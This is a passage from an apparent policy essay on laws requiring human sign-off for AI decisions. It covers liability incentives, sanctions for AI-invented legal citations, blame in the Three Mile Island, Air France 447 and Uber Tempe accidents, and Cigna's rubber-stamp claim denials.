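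Newsom's objection was narrower. He argued in his veto message, Nonalgorithmic reports, that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the bill's provision on lawsuits in the message. The bill's drafters had anticipated the problem of expertise and stated that the Commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed that it had fired a nurse for a dangerous override, the Commissioner would have struggled to tell whether that was a pretext without forming some view of the medicine. The nurses' union National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals permission to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI.

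A veto gives clinicians leverage only if they can bear the consequences of using it. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects the staff who oversee a delivery or ride-hailing platform's algorithms from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. The AI Act has no such protection for an overseer who presses the stop button.

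SB 903 would have created a sign-off mandate for psychotherapy, similar to the Illinois rule on treatment plans but broader. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), AI would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or screen people to see whether they needed therapy. AI could have scored a standard questionnaire and sent the result to a professional, but not interpreted it. The bill would also have required approval before AI could communicate therapeutically with patients, unless the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the system for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. That exception would have let a federal agency remove the need for a therapist's approval of therapeutic communication, which takes up most of a therapist's day.

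LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it as too broad and invited legislators to try again. One of his objections was that it required a professional to approve routine screening results. The shortage of therapists supports both the bill and the veto. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, pointed out that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers and that more people are turning to chatbots. Those people may need protection from bad software, but requiring a professional to approve every screening result could make them wait longer for help.

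Unions did well on AI that day outside health care. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had backed, after union leaders warned that his decisions would affect their support for any presidential campaign. The unions' bargaining power here came from the endorsements they could withhold, not from their members' signatures.

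Five of the laws in force or due to take effect compare as follows.

| Law | Who must act | On which cases | With what power | May the system run if nobody intervenes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | A trained overseer assigned by the deployer | No particular case; the overseer watches the system as a whole | Override or reverse outputs, stop the system | Yes, as long as the deployer has assigned an overseer |
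| EU AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches (same date) | Two competent people, separately | Every match the deployer wants to act on, with possible exceptions for police and border agencies | Confirm or reject the match | It may search, but the deployer may not act on a match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence over the decision | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Change the decision | No, unless a contract, a law or consent allows it |
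| California's 2024 insurance law | A licensed physician or other licensed health care professional | Every decision on whether care is medically necessary | Make the decision | No |
| California's AB 1979 (from January 2027) | A licensed health care professional | Care informed by clinical decision support | Exercise independent judgement | It may make recommendations, but may not independently perform work reserved for licence holders |

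## Does liability law keep a responsible person in place?

Even if the law lets a bank's software assess loans unattended, the bank can still have a reason to pay someone to check the decisions, because it may have to pay for the software's mistakes. Liability law can therefore keep people in work that no licensing rule or oversight duty protects. But it only makes firms pay for mistakes, so a firm can stop checking if the mistakes cost less than the checks.

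### How a mistake becomes a bill

To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the physician gave worse care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. Law360 reports that the reason for the physician's error matters less, so trusting the software too much is a poor defence.

US courts sometimes decide what counts as reasonable care using a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies it to AI. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss (B < P × L). A hospital that stops having physicians check its software must be able to defend that choice in these terms. If it keeps the checks, it can point to the physicians' signatures as evidence of care.

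This reason for keeping physicians could fade. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may evolve to include AI. If competent physicians come to rely on a tool without checking it, a hospital that does the same will be harder to fault. Htin adds that some tools detect patterns in scans that people can't see. A clinician can't verify such a result no matter how much effort they put in, so B, the burden of checking, is effectively infinite and the formula no longer supports a duty to check.

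Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A hospital that employs the physician who signs is therefore still liable for that physician's negligence, though it benefits if the physician catches errors. It may gain more from a physician who works as an independent contractor, as many in US hospitals do, because contractors usually have their own malpractice insurance. Software isn't an employee, so a claimant may have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing or supervising it. That could make software look cheaper than staff, but courts won't necessarily let companies avoid liability for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

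Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Makers of drugs and medical devices have a reason to want a physician between the product and the patient, because US law usually lets them meet their duty to warn by warning the physician. Contracts can add protection. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor with such a term wants a human to sign off, however good its software is. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If so, such terms may not protect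 vendors for long.

The European Union has made it harder for manufacturers to avoid liability by blaming a human overseer. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), member states must put the recast Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim too difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's mistake contributed. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan by software.

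The companion AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in February 2025, would have covered fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. Such claims still depend mostly on each country's negligence law. European developers may therefore have less reason to insist on a human signature, while the hospitals and employers that use their software have roughly the same incentive as before.

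### Signing court papers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper filed for a client in a US federal civil case, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the paper's legal claims. This applies even if a junior colleague or an AI system wrote the draft. If a lawyer breaks the rule, the firm normally shares responsibility, so it has a reason to make sure its lawyers read what they sign.

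Many lawyers have filed court documents containing material invented by AI, such as citations to cases that don't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the Paris-based law lecturer Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions that deal with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from US courts, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), published by the legal software company Vaquill. US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and then to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

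These are counts of decisions, and not every decision ends in a penalty. Vaquill also keeps a selective list of 19 US matters in which a court penalised a lawyer. The amounts range from $2,000 to $110,204, and most of the larger sum was the other side's legal fees. In 13 of the 19, the court imposed a non-financial penalty, such as suspending the lawyer or removing them from the case. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other misconduct.

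Several of these matters involved lawyers who had signed or filed work they had not read. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's in-house AI platform to draft motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Two other lawyers signed the motions without reviewing them. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi fined two local lawyers $1,000 each and disqualified them over filings they had neither drafted nor reviewed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two, sparing a local lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute.

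Courts do punish lawyers for signing work they haven't read, but the fines are often small. A busy lawyer might save more than $1,000 worth of time by not reviewing a few briefs, and most of those briefs would cause no trouble. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit wrote in March 2026 that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate" and ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each.

We can't tell from the counts how often lawyers sign briefs without reading them, because an accurate brief looks the same either way. The rise probably reflects both wider use of AI and closer checking by judges and opponents. Invented citations are also unusually easy to expose, because anyone with a legal database can look them up, whereas a brief that overlooks the client's best argument may never attract attention. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh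 and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. As tools improve, sanctions could fall even if lawyers read no more than they do now.

About 885 of the US decisions concern people who represented themselves. Rule 11 applies to them too, but it lets them sign their own papers, so a person using a chatbot only needs to be willing to take responsibility for what they file.

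Where a lawyer is required, nobody else can take on all of the lawyer's risk. An AI company could agree to pay the lawyer's fines, but the lawyer would still be the one suspended. A lawyer who may lose the right to practise therefore has good reason to refuse to sign, whatever the client or vendor promises to pay.

### Companies that carry the risk themselves

In medicine, a company has already replaced one kind of human review by accepting liability. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease made by the company now called Digital Diagnostics. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a specialist reading the photographs first. The company accepted malpractice liability for the test's results when clinics use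 it as directed, and carries insurance for it.

Clinics had good reason to want that promise, since few primary-care physicians could check the result themselves. The company was in a good position to make it because the test has one narrow purpose and a trial with 900 participants had measured its accuracy. The software detected about 87 percent of patients with the disease and cleared about 90 percent of those without it. An insurer could estimate the claims from those figures. Specialists still treat the patients the software refers, but liability law has not kept them reading every photograph.

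Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions under a Utah pilot programme, has been less consistent about liability. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacy professor David Nau said the company had acknowledged that it and its physicians were liable for any problems the system created. But its public terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

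The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the pilot, objected in a memorandum of 6 May, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes physicians to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer outright, and removing both the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the damages cap for AI renewals. Some US courts already refuse to enforce such waivers, but a patient who reads one may never consult a lawyer. If a company can remove a physician and also avoid the physician's liability, part of its apparent saving comes from leaving injured patients to bear the cost.

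According to Nau, a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides without individual review. Pharmacists would see the name of a physician who had not considered the prescription.

A company also needs enough assets or insurance to keep its promise to pay. In January 2026, new standard wording became available that US insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. These exclusions are optional, and professional malpractice cover is sold separately, so companies can still look for insurance elsewhere. A large company can pay claims from its own funds, but a start-up may not be able to. The exclusions also don't give companies a clear reason to keep people, because they depend on whether AI caused the harm. An insurer might refuse a claim even if an employee had approved the output.

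Bauer considers whether a promise to pay could show clients, who can't easily check for themselves, that a firm keeps competent people ready to step in when its AI fails. The promised payment has to be large because clients can't always prove a failure. If a failure costs the client v, and the client can prove it with probability θ, the payment has to be at least v/θ to make up for the loss on average. For a $10,000 loss that the client can prove half the time, that is $20,000. The promise works only if the firm has the money and a court is willing to enforce a payment of twice the actual loss.

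US courts generally won't enforce an agreed payment that works as a penalty. In Bauer's model, a firm's promise to pay can't distinguish competent firms from others if courts allow only compensation. Promises could also fail if firms lost their insurance, because they could then afford to pay less. Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources and did not measure how clients or courts behave, so it doesn't show how often these obstacles arise.

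### Physicians' attempt to share the liability

The American Medical Association argues that physicians currently risk being held liable for failures they can't prevent. Its issue brief *Liability for Clinical AI*, released on 29 October 2026, assigns accountability according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). Developers would be accountable for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

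*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and use is outside their control. The AMA's brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, under which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

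In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform.

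These proposals could strengthen or weaken physicians' position. If liability falls on whoever has authority over a decision, a hospital that wants a physician to answer for it must give the physician enough information and power to change it. That would make physicians' refusals more credible. But a physician who is immune from suit gives the hospital less protection, so the hospital has less reason to pay for a signature that no statute requires. An AI company with full insurance could tell hospitals that they no longer need a physician to share the risk. The AMA's separate campaign for laws that keep physicians in charge would then matter more.

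A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, would go much further in replacing the physician. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the bill would let states license companies to provide care through AI, even without a human supervising each case. The company would owe duties to the patient, but the physician it named as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. The bill would also cap the damages that participants in its regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules, could owe for losses such as pain and suffering. The cap would reduce a company's financial risk by shifting some of it to patients.

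### A signature that costs more than it saves

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive changes. Suppose a company's AI handles insurance, medical or legal cases, and makes a harmful error in 1 case out of 1,000. Each error costs the company $30,000 in claims. A professional who reviews and signs each case costs $20 a time and catches half of the errors. The expected saving per case is

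error rate × share caught × cost of a claim = 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $30,000 = $15.

The company loses $5 on every signature, so it keeps the professional only if the law requires it to. Changing only the error rate gives the following result.

| Harmful errors (invented) | Liability saved per signature | Cost of the signature | Company's choice without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $30 | $20 | Keep the signer |
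| 1 in 1,000 | $15 | $20 | Drop the signer |
| 1 in 5,000 | $3 | $20 | Drop the signer |
| 1 in 50,000 | $0.30 | $20 | Drop the signer |

The signer becomes unprofitable once errors are rarer than 1 in 750. If juries punished companies for leaving AI unsupervised, the signer would stay profitable at lower error rates. Suppose a claim cost $60,000 when no human had reviewed the case. At 1 error in 1,000 cases, the company would expect to pay $60 per case in claims without a signer and $15 with one, so it would keep the signer to save $45. At 1 in 5,000, the signer would save only $9 per case, and the company would drop the signer.

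The company could also buy a cheaper signature. If $20 pays for six minutes of a professional's time, $3 pays for less than one, and someone working that fast would probably catch far fewer errors. Even a signer who caught none might be worth paying if the signature moved part of the cost of claims to the signer's insurer, or gave the company someone to blame (what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone"). At 1 error in 1,000 cases, the AI causes $30 in expected claims per case. If a $2 signature moved a tenth of that to someone else, the company would save $3, which is more than the signature costs. At 1 error in 5,000, it would save only 60 cents, which is less than the signature costs.

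A legal requirement can be justified even when the company would rather drop the signer, because injured people often recover less than they lose, and many never sue. Suppose each error does $45,000 of harm but costs the company only $30,000 on average. At 1 error in 1,000, the signature costs $20 and prevents $22.50 of expected harm, so it is worth having overall, although the company still loses $5 on it. Once errors are rarer than about 1 in 1,125, the signature costs more than the harm it prevents, and supporters of the requirement have to rely on other reasons, such as a patient's interest in having a person to question, or the bargaining power of the people who sign.

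Signers also have much more bargaining power under a mandate than under liability law alone. Suppose the company earns $100 on each case before it pays the signer. Under liability law alone, signers will lose the work if they demand more than $15 a case at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, or more than $3 at 1 in 5,000. Under a mandate, the company can't complete the case without them, so signers who refuse together could demand almost the whole $100 at any error rate. The company could then gain up to $100 a case by getting the mandate repealed, minus any liability the signatures still saved it.

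## Who takes the blame when the signer had little control?

A company may pay a signer who catches no errors if that person will take some of the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this role after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She argues that designers, managers, regulators and operators all share control over an automated system, but that responsibility for its failures tends to fall on the nearest operator, who may have had little control. A moral crumple zone therefore protects the technology rather than the person operating it.

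This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish writes mainly about how the American public and press assign blame rather than legal liability, but she expects public perceptions to influence official reports and courts.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

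By Elish's account, the control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. With many alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The operators could control the pumps but didn't have the information they needed to use them correctly. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

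The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, had more information to act on. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft's computers stopped preventing stalls. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and a recorded voice warned of a stall. Pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall, and Elish accepts that the crew had enough time and knowledge to recover.

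But the controls made this harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his stick, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand.

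Elish argues that pilots get blamed partly because of the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the pilot gets that time and the handover still goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's.

French judges have since blamed Airbus and Air France instead. Only the companies stood trial, because the pilots had died. A lower court acquitted both in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes caused the accident, and faulted Air France for failing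 to train crews for the situation. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court, and France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that Air France is appealing too.

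Blame can therefore move from the operator to the company, but here it took 17 years. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Technicians escaped blame partly because the press didn't report the accidents until nearly two years after the first one, by which time inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't have known about the fault, because the machine's display indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. An operator who could have noticed something is easier to blame. Software that displays every detail of a prescription before the physician signs may help the physician catch an error, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards that nobody could have known.

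### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she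 would walk into the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because it was worried about false alarms. The system gave Vasquez no warning during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez began to steer almost at the moment of the collision.

Her phone account had been streaming the television show *The Voice* throughout the trip. In-car video showed her looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been checking work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

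The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed:

- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
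- In autumn 2017 Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars.
- Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and there is no evidence that it had ever reviewed Vasquez's videos.
- The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works.

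Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in March 2019. The prosecutor's letter gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, says Uber had quickly settled with the family of Herzberg, the woman killed. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide in 2020, and DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* reports that she pleaded not guilty.

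In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber sent her out without a second employee.

### What blame does to bargaining power

Uber's procedures required an operator in every test car, but it didn't have to be Vasquez. The job required an ordinary driving licence and at least three weeks of training, and Uber had 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe. If one of them had refused to drive alone, another could have taken the shift.

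Physicians and lawyers take much longer to train, but an employer that mainly wants someone to take the blame for errors can still choose among everyone with the right licence. That includes careless reviewers, who can take the same blame as careful ones and sign faster.

Blame can weaken the signer's position further. If a signer holds up a case, the manager sees the delay that day, while a missed error may come to light years later or never, so the signer is under everyday pressure to approve. Each case approved unread also adds to what the signer could be punished for, and a signer who has approved thousands this way can't easily report the practice to a regulator without confessing to it.

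The same exposure can strengthen a signer by making a refusal more credible. A hospital may doubt that a physician will walk out over pay, but it can easily believe that the physician won't risk a licence to meet its quota. Regulators and patients are also likely to accept that reason. Since every signer faces the same risk, a profession can organise around it, for instance by agreeing on a minimum time for each review. Pilots already dispute blame collectively. In *Crash du vol AF447*, the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the 2026 convictions and said it had always found it unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible.

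Signers could also demand more pay for the risk. Suppose a physician signs 20,000 AI-drafted decisions a year, 1 in 5,000 contains a harmful error that the physician misses, and 1 in 100 of those errors ends in a penalty that costs the physician $500,000 (all invented numbers). The expected loss is

20,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/100 × $500,000 = $20,000 a year,

or $1 per signature. A physician who knows this should want at least $1 more for each one. But that dollar only covers the expected loss, so it leaves the physician no better off than someone with a safer job. It would take leverage to get more than that. A physician who underestimates the risk, or badly needs the work, may not even get the dollar.

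Blame is most useful to signers who know about it in advance and can control their working conditions. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and also the "final authority" over its operation, so a pilot who will be blamed for a flight can refuse to make it. Vasquez was responsible for watching the road but had no say over the braking software or the size of the crew. After the fatal crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and let any employee in the division request a halt to testing over safety concerns. Operators with leverage might have won these changes before the crash.

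### When the signer deserves blame

Some signers had enough control to deserve the blame. The lawyers whom judges fined for citing invented cases could have looked those cases up in minutes. Vasquez's case is more mixed. Uber gave her a task that people do badly, then took away the safeguards that might have made up for it, but she could have put the phone away and braked. Punishing her was defensible, but prosecuting only her is harder to defend, given how much of the danger came from decisions she had no control over.

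Elish herself thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. If nobody has to sign, responsibility may be spread so thinly among programmers, managers and suppliers that victims can't hold anyone to account. This is a serious worry for criminal law, which usually looks for one person's fault. It matters less for compensation. Herzberg's family settled with Uber, which could afford to pay far more than Vasquez. The settlement also contradicts *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which says that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form" and that civil as well as criminal liability fell on the employee.

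They propose matching blame to each party's contribution. They point to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could show whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, because victims lost part of their compensation whenever one employer had gone out of business. A court could avoid this problem by letting the victim claim the full amount from the company and then deciding how much of it, if any, the signer should bear.

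### Clear blame or a clear explanation

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that it is hard to design a system that makes both the blame and the reasons for a decision clear. They borrow a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of what a step-by-step procedure can work out. The software is an "oracle machine", which can pause to ask an outside source a question, and the person is that source. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results. Stopping the process doesn't count as a result. This gives three arrangements, which the paper illustrates with a route planner.

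| Arrangement | Real questions to the person | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the process continue or stop it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the result | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, potentially without limit | Work out the destination, timing and stops together |

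Each real question reveals something about what the software is doing, so asking more of them makes a decision easier to explain. It also makes blame harder to assign, because after a long exchange investigators may be unable to tell which answer or calculation led to the harm, even with a full record. If a person only approves the final result, it is clear who approved it, but that person may have no idea how the software reached it.

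A company that wants someone to blame therefore has a reason to choose the arrangement in which the signer understands least. That arrangement is also likely to be the quickest and the easiest to staff. When the signer is closely involved in the work, their knowledge shapes the result, so they are harder to replace, and the company can't point to one decision as their mistake.

Trivial monitoring is the weakest role in this scheme, but it can still give people leverage if the law requires their sign-off and so lets them block the result. For example, physicians can block a finished prescription by refusing to sign it.

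Chiodo and colleagues argue informally that the trade-off is unavoidable, but they don't prove it within their model. If the software always gives the same output for the same inputs, investigators could rerun a case with one of the person's answers changed to see whether the harm would still have happened. A signature at the end makes blame easy to assign but doesn't make it accurate, because it shows who approved the result, not whether they had the time or information to judge it.

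## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Laws that require human review usually assume that the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws, and found that they rarely cite any evidence for this assumption. When policymakers mention research, they usually do so to warn that people rely too heavily on algorithms.

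According to Green, the vast majority of studies suggest that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He adds that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them. If the reviewers can't recognise a false match, the rule permits a risky use without making it safer. The agency and its vendor can also blame the employee who approved the result.

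Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and to show evidence that any human review it proposes works. The agency couldn't start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Citizens would gain some leverage because they could withhold approval, but the employees who review individual cases would gain none.

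Testing a whole system can also reveal faults that reviewers of individual cases can't see. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians couldn't work out these rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

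Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing because companies and commentators use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send data to an operator whose commands go back to the machine. A system that decides on loans or benefits has no such loop. In everyday speech, people who are "kept in the loop" receive information and usually don't have to act on it, which may be a fair description of many reviewers. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is of it. They present no new data on reviewers, so their paper doesn't show how common the practice is.

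### The Cigna denials

One of the best-documented cases of rubber-stamp review, at the US health insurer Cigna, began long before today's AI. Many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used software to check claims against PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a list of the conditions for which it would pay for particular tests and treatments. The software flagged claims that didn't match, and physicians employed by Cigna then denied them in batches with an electronic signature. Former employees said the physicians didn't look at patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

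Internal records showed more than 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of physicians' time. One physician denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken Cigna 25,000 hours, or about 70 physicians working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more physicians.

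Before PxDx, the cost of review protected patients. Denying a claim could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test without review. That protection disappeared once a signature cost almost nothing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review, to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

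Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the few patients who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna physician upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine care and doesn't deny anyone treatment, since the review happens afterwards. It added in a later statement that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim, and that Medicare's administrators have used similar checks (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

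Nobody has published an error rate for the denials, so many of them may still have been correct. A congressional letter to Cigna in May 2023 cited an overturn rate of about 80 percent, but for a different process, in which patients ask for approval before treatment.

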